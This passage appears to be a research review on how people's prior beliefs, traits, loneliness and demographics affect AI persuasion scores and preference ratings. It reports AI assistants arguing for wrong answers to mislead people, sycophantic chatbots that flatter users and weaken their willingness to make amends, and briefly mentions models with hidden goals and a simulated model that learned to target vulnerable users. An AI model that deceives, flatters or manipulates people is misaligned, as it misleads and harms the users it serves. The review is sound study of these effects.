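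The third experiment's figures can also be used to calculate how much a persuasion score depends on who takes part. Jones and colleagues measured how far participants' confidence shifted towards the assistant's answer, counting a move from complete certainty in one answer to complete certainty in the other as 100 points. In the first four conversations, participants moved 53 points towards the assistant's answer when they had disagreed with it, and 8 points away from it when they had agreed.

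Much of this gap comes from the scale. Participants' average confidence before these conversations was 87%. At that level, someone who already agreed with the assistant could move only 6.5 points further towards it, while someone who favoured the opposite answer could move 93.5 points.

The same participants agreed with the assistant on some questions and disagreed on others. Suppose, though, that a developer tests a model on a single issue, and that the people on each side of it respond as these participants did. The average score is then:

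share who disagree × 53 + share who agree × (−8)

| Panel members who disagree with the model | Average shift towards the model |
|---|---|
| **20%** | 4 points |
| **50%** | 23 points |
| **80%** | 41 points |
| **100%** | 53 points |

The same model makes the same arguments in every row. A company that tested it on an evenly split panel would correctly report 23 points, and a critic who recruited mostly opponents would correctly report 41. A panel used to predict the model's effect on a country needs the same balance of opinion as that country, while a panel used to measure how far the model can move opponents should consist of opponents. Reporting the two groups separately would serve both purposes, since readers could then calculate the average for any mixture.

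Part of the 8-point fall may not be due to the model, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one when asked again. The experiment had no control group that answered twice without advice, which would have shown how large this drift was. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 1.4 points among participants who chatted with a model about something else.

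### Prior beliefs about politics, conspiracies and investments

Opponents also moved further than average in the UK political study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had 76,977 participants, enough to make the comparison precise. Supporters had less room to move, so the result does not show that opponents were more open-minded.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested how much persuasion depends on the distance between a person's initial view and the AI's. The researchers asked 240 people in the US who had invested in shares to rank three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments. An AI assistant then argued for its own ranking, and the participants ranked the companies again. There was no correct ranking, and the researchers rotated the assistant's through all six possible orders regardless of what the participant thought, so anyone who reshuffled their list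 at random would on average have ended up no closer to it.

Rahman and colleagues found that people who started further from the assistant's ranking moved further towards it (a correlation of 0.40), although they thought its advice was less correct. These people also had more room to move. When the researchers divided each person's movement by the most they could have moved, the link with starting distance disappeared. A persuasion test that reports only average movement would therefore have made the people who disagreed most with the assistant look the most easily persuaded.

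In the conspiracy experiments, all the participants started out disagreeing with the model's position. Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, kept those who rated their belief in it at 50 or more out of 100, and had the model argue against it. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points. This is useful evidence about believers, but the figure isn't directly comparable with the average of 9.4 points in the UK study, which included people on both sides of each question.

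Firm believers did not resist noticeably more than others. The effect was 0.9 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in initial belief, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Relative to the control group, belief fell by 9.8 points among people who said the theory was very important to their view of the world and by 14.7 points among the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. Even among those whose friends and family mostly shared the belief, the conversations reduced it by about 7 points.

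This differs from the finding of Jones and colleagues that confident people are harder to persuade. They mostly counted how many participants switched sides, which requires a large change in belief from someone who is 95% sure. The conspiracy experiments measured the size of the change, so a fall from 95 to 80 counted as a 15-point effect. The same conversation with a firm believer could therefore be recorded as a failure under the first method and a substantial effect under the second.

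Party made no clear difference either. The conversations reduced Republicans' belief by 4.5 points less than Democrats', but the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.2 points less to 1.2 points more. The overall effect was about 13 points, so a large difference between the parties remains possible. Participants also chose their own conspiracy theories, and Republicans and Democrats may have chosen different ones. To test whether one party's supporters are easier to persuade, researchers would need to give both sides the same claims, including some that each side would like to be true.

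### Conflicting results on thinking style

Need for cognition is a questionnaire measure of how much a person likes effortful thinking. Jones and colleagues found that students who scored higher were harder to persuade, with the assistant's success rate 3.9 points lower for each standard deviation increase in score. The questionnaire covered ten traits, and after correction for the other nine, this result fell just short of significance. A similar result for shifts in confidence was significant after correction. The students filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so having just given in to an assistant, or held out against one, might have affected how they described themselves.

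In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report the opposite: people with a higher need for cognition said their opinions had changed more after talking to an AI model, as did people who were more agreeable, more extraverted or more trusting of AI. In their Talk2AI project, 770 Italian adults had one conversation a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each participant wrote at least 50 words about their own view, exchanged ten messages with one of four AI models, and then rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

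Costello and colleagues studied a related trait, actively open-minded thinking, which is the willingness to revise one's beliefs in light of evidence. They used data on 623 people from an earlier conspiracy experiment. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait reduced their belief by 3.7 points more, on average.

| | Jones and colleagues | Carrillo and colleagues | Costello and colleagues |
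|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | US psychology students | Italian adults | Believers in a conspiracy theory |
| **Trait** | Need for cognition | Need for cognition | Open-minded thinking |
| **Model's task** | Defend an assigned answer, true or false | Respond to the participant's own view | Argue against the theory |
| **Measure of change** | Participant adopts the model's answer | Participant's own estimate of change | Fall in belief, relative to a control group |
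| **Higher scorers** | Changed less | Reported more change | Changed more |

The difference in measures could explain much of the conflict between the two results on need for cognition. The Italian participants' confidence in their original views changed little over the four weeks, though many reported that the conversations had influenced them. Carrillo and colleagues advise reading the reported change as a sense of having been influenced, not as a lasting change of belief. People who enjoy thinking may be quicker to notice, or to admit, that an argument made them think.

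How people fill out questionnaires could also produce the Italian result. Some people give high ratings to almost anything, and they would score high on trust in AI, enjoyment of thinking and opinion change whether or not the model had influenced them. The study describes no control group to show how much opinion change people report after a neutral conversation. Its title says that models can persuade only susceptible people, a much stronger claim than this design can support.

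Differences between the arguments are another possible explanation. Careful thinkers should accept good arguments more readily and bad ones less readily. In the largest of the three student experiments, the final argument was always for a wrong answer. In the conspiracy experiments, the model relied mostly on evidence. When Costello and colleagues told it to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by an average of 3.8 points instead of 10.9, so participants were responding to the substance. If this explanation is right, people who enjoy thinking should be persuaded more than others by true arguments and less by false ones. An experiment could test that by measuring the trait first and then giving every participant both kinds of argument.

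The samples also differed, though it is hard to say which way this would shift the results. Of the 2,545 people invited to join the Italian study, 814 completed all four conversations. Those who stayed for a month may have been unusually interested in the exercise. The students came from a single university.

For choosing judges, the size of the effect of need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking) matters more than its direction. A difference of one standard deviation in this trait changed the assistant's success rate by about 4 percentage points in the student experiments. Among people with the right answer, the difference between 50% and 90% confidence changed the success rate by about 22 points. A developer would gain rather little by comparison from selecting judges for need for cognition.

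### Conflicting results on expertise

Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who claimed more expertise were more confident and more often right in the initial quiz, but they were no harder for the assistants to mislead. In probability they were slightly easier to mislead, though this could be a chance result from testing several subject areas.

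Few of these people were experts. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and 19% were "none". The researchers may also have hidden some of the benefit of knowledge by picking each participant's most or least confident answers for discussion, since people with different levels of knowledge then discussed questions about which they felt similarly sure. The result is good evidence that a course or two in physics does not make someone hard to mislead, but it is weak evidence about physicists.

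The investors had a wider range of experience, with 88 calling themselves advanced or expert and 152 beginner or intermediate. Rahman and colleagues found that the less experienced group felt more influenced by the assistant (5.1 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale) and gained more confidence from the conversation. Of the less experienced investors, 52% changed their ranking, compared with 39% of the more experienced. The less experienced moved 1.4 points towards the assistant and the more experienced moved 1.0, on a scale where 4 points separate complete disagreement from complete agreement.

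The gaps in how influenced and how confident people felt remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but the gaps in behaviour did not. This is weak evidence against a real difference in behaviour, because the study was small for this purpose. With groups of 88 and 152, a true gap in movement as large as the one observed would reach significance only a little more than half the time, even without correction. The researchers had planned the sample to test personalised advice and treat their analysis of expertise as exploratory.

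The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. One found no protection from expertise, but its sample had hardly any experts. The other found modest differences that it could not establish firmly. A change of mind also meant different things in the two tasks. A student who abandoned the right answer made a mistake, but a beginner who adopted the assistant's ranking of three comparable companies did not, since it can be sensible to take advice on an unfamiliar subject. A test of whether expertise protects judges from being misled needs real experts, false claims in their field and some way to check the answers.

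### Trust in AI and experience with it

The best evidence on trust comes from three experiments on conspiracy beliefs, with 2,594 participants in total. Costello and colleagues measured trust in AI on a seven-point scale before the conversations, then compared people who discussed their conspiracy theory with people who discussed something else. Each extra point of trust was associated with a further 2.1-point fall in belief. This link was similar in all three experiments, so it is much more convincing than the sex difference, which appeared only once.

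But the conversations also worked without high trust, reducing belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. Carrillo and colleagues found that trust was the strongest predictor of how much change people reported, but that result has the same weaknesses as their result on need for cognition.

Distrustful judges would therefore be somewhat harder to sway, but not immune. Ratings of trust also don't reliably show who has been swayed. The more experienced investors rated the assistant as more honest and ethical than the beginners did, but apparently followed it less. Rahman and colleagues also found that an assistant could become more persuasive without becoming more trusted. When it tied its arguments to the participant's job, age, income and values, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not. Participants noticed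 the personalization and felt more influenced. But their ratings of the assistant's trustworthiness, intelligence and advice hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only those ratings would have missed the effect.

There is much less evidence on AI literacy (knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail). Carrillo and colleagues recorded only whether people were familiar with models like ChatGPT, which does not distinguish casual users from people who understand the models' weaknesses. Among the investors, 77% used AI tools at least once a day, and the assistant still changed nearly half of the rankings. Frequent use evidently does not make people immune to persuasion, but the sample included so few occasional users that it is hard to tell whether frequent use offers any protection.

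Recognising an AI model does not seem to offer much protection either. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or a machine. Of those who talked to the model, 94% correctly identified it as AI, yet it persuaded 69% of them in the final conversation. The feedback experiments suggest that specific knowledge of a model's mistakes is more useful than a general warning. Students who learned that their assistant had been wrong four times became much more cautious. Everyone received a warning that the assistant "may not always be correct", but many were still easy to mislead.

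### Demographics

Age, education and religion did not clearly change the effect of the conspiracy conversations. Education came closest, with an effect 2.6 points smaller for each standard deviation increase, just short of significance even before any correction. For age, the estimate was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Costello and colleagues can therefore rule out a very strong influence of age within their sample, but they could easily have missed smaller differences.

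Demographics can still affect a score through what people believe. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants who named a conspiracy theory were less likely than those who did not to be Democrats (39% against 52%) and to be college graduates (55% against 61%). A panel with more graduates might therefore contain fewer believers and produce a different average score, even if graduates and non-graduates responded identically to the same argument. Balancing a panel by education would only partly correct for this, because many graduates also believed in conspiracy theories. Asking panel members about their beliefs before the test is more direct.

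## Trials of warm and flattering chatbots: does loneliness change the ratings?

The trials that come closest to a direct test give little support to the idea that lonely people rate warm, flattering chatbots higher than other people do. The idea is plausible because lonely people may gain more from a chatbot that is friendly and takes their side. If it were true, training on ratings from a pool with many lonely people would make models warmer and more flattering than most users want.

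Loneliness is the feeling of lacking company or connection, however many friends someone has. Warmth is different from flattery, since a warm reply can tell someone that they are wrong, but the two often go together. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model to be colder or warmer. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest.

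### What the hypothesis predicts

A lonely person might rate every chatbot generously because any conversation is welcome. That would not affect a comparison between two answers, because both would get the same extra points. Loneliness affects comparisons only if it widens the gap between a warm answer and a plain one. The table illustrates both cases with invented scores out of 100.

| | Warm model | Plain model | Warm model's lead |
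|---|---|---|---|
| **Average rater** | 60 | 53 | 7 |
| **Lonely rater who likes all chatbots more** | 65 | 58 | 7 |
| **Lonely rater who especially likes warmth** | 65 | 53 | 12 |

A study has to test whether loneliness moderates the effect of warmth on ratings. Finding only that lonely people give higher or lower scores is not enough.

Even if lonely raters favor warm answers more than other raters do, they may not decide which answer wins. Suppose a fifth of raters are lonely and choose the warm answer 70% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 60% of the time. The warm answer wins 62% of comparisons, and would still win 60% without the lonely raters. Lonely raters could change which answer wins only if the other raters were close to indifferent or preferred the plain answer.

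### Flattery appeals to most people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on flattering advice with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from an online forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model, assigned at random.

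After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports that they rated the model's answers about half a point higher on a seven-point scale and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

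The preprint also tested whether participants' traits changed the size of these effects. In the first experiment, the traits included age, gender, race and personality, as well as knowledge, use and opinion of AI. None significantly changed how much flattery raised ratings, trust or willingness to return. Some traits, including gender and agreeableness, predicted how people rated the models in general, as with the generous rater in the table.

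The questionnaire for that experiment did not cover loneliness. The results show that flattery appeals to a broad group of people, so a preference for it in rating data can be explained without a lonely minority. They don't rule out that lonely people like flattery more than others do.

The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, which allows a rough comparison of flattery with warmth. A friendly tone, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", didn't significantly change whether people thought they were in the right. It also didn't make flattery more appealing. If anything, flattery did less to bring people back when the tone was friendly, though this result was only just significant.

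Participants' views of the adviser mattered more. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, sycophantic advice had a larger effect on the judgement of participants who saw its source as objective. This evidence is limited because participants rated the adviser's objectivity after reading the advice, and some may have called it objective because it had convinced them.

Participants in these experiments each saw only one kind of advice. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, the last of which let people compare different kinds. In that study, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each of three versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One version supported the participant's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The versions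 had no labels and came in random order.

54.6% of participants said they would most want to keep talking to the sycophantic version, compared with the roughly one third expected if people had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than participants who chose another version to say that it gave the most useful advice.

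As on Arena, people compared models by judging replies to their own messages. But they were asked which model they wanted to keep talking to, and they might have chosen differently if asked which answer was more useful.

### Weak social ties made no clear difference

In their largest study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no model at all. Participants given a model discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. The topics included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, where easy agreement could do harm.

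Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the model and from friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness and their earlier trust in AI advice did not significantly change this effect. Nor did they significantly change sycophancy's effect on the study's other main outcomes: how well people felt other humans understood them, their intellectual humility and their tendency to rate themselves above others.

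A weak social network is close to loneliness but not a measure of it, and these outcomes were not ratings of answers. In an earlier study, 391 people rated the sycophantic model higher for emotional support and for making them feel valued. The size of that effect did not depend on how often they used AI or on whether they would normally confide in someone such as a friend or partner. The paper does not report trait checks for the choice between three styles, which is the result most like a preference rating.

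The three-week study was also small for detecting differences between groups. If the less connected half of participants had responded twice as strongly as the other half, the study would have had only about a one in eight chance of detecting the difference, according to a rough calculation from its published effect. It is therefore stronger evidence that flattery works on well-connected people than that it works equally on everyone.

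### Lonelier people found chatbots less engaging

Kirk and colleagues did measure loneliness. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They varied the vector's strength and sign to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. The coldest was formal and impersonal. The warmest joked, expressed emotions, talked about itself and showed an interest in the user, behaviour the researchers call relationship-seeking. When users asked for a different style, steered models kept their assigned style better than models given written instructions, so participants were less likely to undo it by asking the model to act like a friend.

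The main trial had 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census. Each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal topics or about UK politics. After each conversation they rated the model from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average lead of relationship-seeking over relationship-avoiding versions |
|---|---|
| **Engaging** | 7.4 points |
| **Likeable** | 5.4 points |
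| **Helpful** | 0.2 points (not significant) |

People preferred warmth, but the most popular version of the chatbot was moderately warm, and the warmest one scored lower.

Before the trial, participants filled in questionnaires about loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into a social health score. In the first version of the paper, people whose social health was one standard deviation worse than average rated the models 2.9 points less engaging. If lonely people were generous to chatbots, one would expect the opposite. But they also reported 3.2 points more interest in using AI for companionship in future.

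That 2.9-point difference is for ratings of all the versions combined. A separate analysis tested whether participants' characteristics mattered more for a relationship-seeking chatbot used for personal conversations. None of the 104 tests was significant after correction, so there was no clear sign that lonely people, or any other group, responded especially strongly to warmth.

With so many tests, though, the correction is strict, and a single real difference would have needed a result so strong that chance would produce it only about once in 2,000 tries. A rough calculation from the trial's margins of error suggests that the trial would probably have detected a doubling of the warm versions' lead among people one standard deviation lonelier than average, but could easily have missed an extra two or three points. The analysis was also exploratory, and a later version of the paper leaves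 it out of the main text.

The discussion in the first version lists lonelier users among the groups more susceptible to AI's influence. This fits their greater interest in future AI companionship, but not their lower ratings. A developer who looked only at the ratings given after each conversation would have concluded that chatbots appealed less to lonely people, and would have missed that interest.

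Attitudes to friendly AI predicted ratings much better than loneliness did. Before the trial, the researchers divided participants into enthusiasts and sceptics, mainly by whether they wanted an AI assistant to be warm and personal and whether they found human–AI relationships acceptable. Enthusiasts often scored more than 15 points higher than sceptics on measures such as reliance on the model and distress at losing it. Religious participants found the models 4.8 points more engaging than secular participants did. These differences, like the one for loneliness, appeared across the versions of the model.

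None of this shows whether lonely people are easier to persuade. In the customer-service test by Jiang and colleagues, models with a hidden goal treated customers who had nobody to talk to the same as other customers, but no real customers took part. Participants in the four-week trial also discussed moral dilemmas and charitable donations with their models, in tasks designed to measure persuasion. Kirk and colleagues are reporting those results separately. They measured participants' loneliness beforehand, so the data could be used to test directly whether lonelier people were easier to persuade.

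### First impressions overstate lasting approval

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings showed no such shift between warm and cold versions.

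Most preference ratings come from first encounters, so a developer who relied on them would record the 11-point lead and train the model towards a style whose advantage more than halves within a month. Recruiting less lonely raters would not prevent this mistake, because the advantage shrank in a sample of the general population. Asking the same people again after several weeks would reveal the decline.

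Despite the lower ratings, sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, especially with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their feelings changed and found that 23% came to like their model less while becoming more distressed at parting from it. For every 20 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into this group. Ratings of how engaging a chatbot is can therefore fall while measures of how much people would miss it rise, or the reverse.

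The two long trials had opposite results on whether people feel better understood by a chatbot as they get used to it. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, this feeling grew slightly, and it grew faster with the sycophantic model than with the neutral one. In the four-week UK trial, it fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. The UK measure also covered feeling connected to the model, and half of the UK participants were discussing politics. The models also behaved differently, and people may welcome agreement about a new personal problem for longer than they welcome a chatbot's jokes and talk about itself. If so, ratings of flattering chatbots would fall less over time than ratings of warm ones, but testing this would require a trial that varies flattery and warmth separately.

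Participants in both trials were paid to keep coming back. Ordinary users who tire of a chatbot can stop using it, and the data would then not show their falling approval.

### Wanting company now

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) measured both loneliness, which can last for years, and the wish for company, which may come and go within a day. They randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games every day for three weeks. On the first day, participants completed a 20-question loneliness scale and said how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". In later surveys, they rated how human-like the chatbot or game was, for example whether it had feelings or consciousness.

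Among the 78 people who completed the chatbot condition, loneliness did not predict seeing Replika as human-like (correlation 0.03, margin of error about 0.2), but the wish for company did (correlation 0.40). In the word-game group, neither measure predicted how human-like the games seemed.

Guingrich and Graziano suggest that loneliness scales do not measure people's motivation to connect. Someone who has been lonely for a long time may distrust others and stop seeking contact. Earlier experiments fit this explanation. In one, people who had just written about a time they felt lonely saw a robot as more human-like, perhaps because the task made them want company.

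A developer who screened raters once for chronic loneliness, which is a trait, could miss people who want company during a particular shift, which is closer to a state. The Replika result does not establish that such people give higher ratings. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it had done more good for their social lives, but the same pattern would appear if some people gave high answers to most questions. All participants used the same chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether people who want company prefer a warm chatbot to a plain one.

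### Lonely people may use chatbots more

Lonely people could influence a model by supplying more of the feedback, even if loneliness doesn't change how they rate answers. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who felt less socially connected later increased their use of social chatbots. The researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

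People who want company may also have longer conversations. *If Eleanor Rigby Had Met ChatGPT* (2024) analyzed 79,951 conversations with ChatGPT and found that users looking for someone to talk to averaged 12 turns, compared with 5. If such users accounted for 5% of conversations and every message were equally likely to be rated, they would supply about 11% of the ratings. However, people looking for someone to talk to aren't necessarily lonely, and they may press feedback buttons more or less often than others.

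The evidence from the UK trial on who uses AI for company is more mixed. Before the trial, a third of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. The clearest predictors of such use were being young, using AI heavily and already liking the idea of friendly AI. The analysis also included social health, but Kirk and colleagues do not list it among the clearest predictors. Because the analysis adjusted for overall AI use, it would have missed any effect loneliness had by making people use AI more.

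Heavy use might also make people lonelier. In the *Psychological Science* study, increased use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single-question measure, but not on a broader measure of social connection. Randomised trials test cause and effect better, and they have found little harm over a few weeks. There was no detectable effect of warm versions of the model on social health in the UK trial, or of Replika on loneliness. But the sycophantic model tested by Ibrahim and colleagues left people slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral one did, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale.

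These studies measured how much people used chatbots, so any effect on training data is an inference. They did not record whether lonely users clicked thumbs-up more often or whether a developer trained on those clicks. And if lonely people preferred the same answers as everyone else, extra ratings from them would not change how answers compare.

Lonely users could still change the mix of topics in the feedback. If they talk about personal troubles more often, and people in general like a chatbot to take their side in such conversations, the data will contain more approval of flattery. The topic would then be responsible for the increase, and a developer could correct for it by giving personal conversations less weight, without knowing which users were lonely.

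A model that could recognise lonely users might treat them differently. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to target only 2% of users. But the researchers designed the simulated users to like harmful encouragement, and trials with real people have not found that loneliness similarly makes people like warmth or flattery.

This kind of self-selection matters less for paid raters, because a developer decides which answers they see and how many they rate. They could be more or less lonely than the public, which the developer could check with a short questionnaire when they join. To find out whether loneliness affects their ratings, the developer would then need to give lonely and less lonely raters the same pairs of warm and plain answers and compare their choices.

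## Rating studies across age, ethnicity, politics and country

Developers seldom know how lonely their raters are, but they can easily ask about age, ethnicity, politics and country. Several large studies have compared ratings across these groups and found some clear differences, notably between younger and older people. Opinions also vary widely within each group.

### How HUMAINE separates overlapping groups

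Petrova and colleagues built HUMAINE, a public ranking of 28 models, from the ratings of their 23,404 participants. It covers 22 groups of raters: three age groups and four ethnic groups in both the US and the UK, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK.

Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, so they could compare the replies. After at least three turns, participants picked the better model or declared a tie on four particular qualities, such as reasoning or communication style, and then overall.

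A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of these groups, and her choice could reflect any of them. Petrova and colleagues therefore used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each AI model an overall skill score and adjusts it for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Model A's advantage over model B with a particular rater is:

advantage = (skill_A − skill_B) + (adjustments_A − adjustments_B) / √3

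Here adjustments_A is the sum of A's three adjustments for that rater's groups. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The chance that the rater picks A is then:

P(A wins) = exp(advantage) / (exp(advantage) + exp(−advantage) + t)

A larger t means more ties. Suppose t is 0.22, and A's advantage is 0.1 with younger raters and −0.1 with older ones. A would win about 50% of comparisons among younger raters and 41% among older ones, and about 10% of comparisons in each group would be ties.

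The method estimates all the scores and adjustments together. The adjustment for age grows if young people of every party favour A, and the adjustment for politics grows if Democrats of every age do. The method also estimates from the data how much groups typically differ, and pulls uncertain adjustments towards zero, so a few odd ratings from a small group can't move a ranking far.

The formula assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. Petrova and colleagues checked this by comparing how often people with different combinations of these traits declared ties. In the US, the effects of age and politics came close to adding up, but the effect of ethnicity combined less predictably with either of them. Departures from the assumption were larger in the UK, though some combinations had very little data; Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, made only 26 comparisons.

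### Age changed the rankings most

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. It ranked fifth among Americans aged 55 and over and tenth among Britons of that age. A developer who tested only young Americans would have concluded that it was the best of the 28 models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people and ranked first in the older groups in both countries.

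Some of this movement must be chance. Petrova and colleagues could not reliably separate many of the lower-ranked models, and a few ratings can reorder models that are nearly level. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. If 2,200 comparisons were spread evenly over 28 models, each model would appear in about 157, enough to estimate a 50% win rate only to within about 8 points. Pooling data across groups makes the estimates more precise, but the shifts for politics and ethnicity could still be largely noise. Chance is less likely to explain the shift across age groups, which was about twice as large.

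Participants also chose their own topics. If older people ask more about their health and younger people more about technology, a model that is better at one subject could rank differently in the two groups, even if everyone judges by the same standards.

Prolific, which employs the researchers, gains if developers decide they need carefully balanced panels. The researchers have published their data, so others can check the rankings.

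HUMAINE provides little evidence on whether groups differ over safety. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% on the overall winner. In most conversations, participants asked for information, often about health, sport, technology or cooking. Such conversations rarely give a model the chance to do anything unsafe, so raters had little to compare. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing trust, ethics and safety with specially designed conversations.

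### Stable choices in everyday dilemmas

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found much smaller differences between groups. They asked 550 raters, mostly from the US and UK, to choose the better of two actions in everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the team does asks whether to admit being afraid. About ten people judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas.

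One action in each dilemma expressed a psychological trait, such as empathy or assertiveness, and the other went against it. The table shows how often members of each group chose the action that expressed the trait.

| Trait | Women | Men | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55+ | US | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assertiveness** | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| **Emotion regulation** | 47% | 48% | 48% | 51% | 46% | 50% |
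| **Empathy** | 41% | 43% | 47% | 42% | 42% | 42% |

The gaps by age and country were about 2 points for impulsiveness. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the choices as consistent across the groups they recorded, but give no significance tests. They did not record ethnicity or politics.

Groups with similar averages can still disagree about particular dilemmas. Suppose younger people choose the empathetic action 70% of the time in one dilemma and 14% of the time in another, while older people do the reverse. Both groups average 42% despite disagreeing sharply on both dilemmas. The study had only about ten raters per dilemma, too few to test for this.

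### Whether the question explains the difference

The two studies may seem to disagree partly because they report their results differently. Ranks can make small differences look large. If the win rates of 28 models were evenly spread between 30% and 70%, neighbouring models would be about 1.5 points apart, and a 4-point change in a model's win rate would move it nearly three places. A move of three places is roughly the average shift across age groups in HUMAINE. The dilemma study's researchers call their results consistent, although some of the gaps they found are as large as 4 or 5 points.

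The raters were also judging different things. In the dilemmas, they chose between two actions, each described in a few words. In HUMAINE, they compared whole conversations, which differed in length, tone and layout as well as content. Younger and older people could agree that the manager should hide his fear and still disagree about how long that advice should be. Magistral Medium ranked second for smooth interaction but only twelfth for trust, ethics and safety, so its appeal seems to have depended partly on its conversational style.

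The question asked probably explains some of the difference, but the studies also differed in their topics, measures and groups. An experiment could separate these by giving younger and older raters the same pairs of answers. The two answers would differ only in the action they recommend in some pairs, and only in style in the rest.

### Earlier evidence on safety ratings

DICES, an earlier public dataset, lets researchers compare how different groups of raters judge safety. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke an early chatbot into unsafe replies. In the more balanced of the dataset's two parts, 123 US raters each judged the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. In the other part, raters in the US and India judged 990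 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

In an example from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait for the user's return. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. Women and men differed much less, at 61% and 55%.

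The 34-point racial gap has a margin of error of about 27 points. It is also not a typical difference, because the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration. Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found that combinations of traits mattered. For instance, ethnicity and gender interacted strongly among South Asian and East Asian women. They also found that Indigenous raters were particularly sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, but only 10 raters identified as Indigenous.

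Newer datasets cover newer models and a wider range of topics, but DICES remains useful because so many people judged each conversation that researchers can compare groups on the same material.

### Preferences across countries

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) broadened the comparison to 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants held up to six conversations in English, some on any subject they liked and others about their values or something controversial. At the start of each conversation, they scored replies from up to four of 21 models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

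The models' rankings varied by region. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the US, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. But when the researchers drew random samples of 100 people, the results varied so much that any of the ten leading models could rank first. Some of the regional shifts may therefore be due to chance.

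PRISM also supports the worry about topics in HUMAINE. Kirk and colleagues found that older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Rankings also changed with the subject. One model did well in controversial conversations but poorly in unguided ones, and another did the reverse.

They also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. In the US sample, the model chosen by a panel of 100 White people tended to suit the population as a whole better than the model chosen by a representative panel of 100, but it suited non-White people less well. Even the most popular model was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with 25% by chance.

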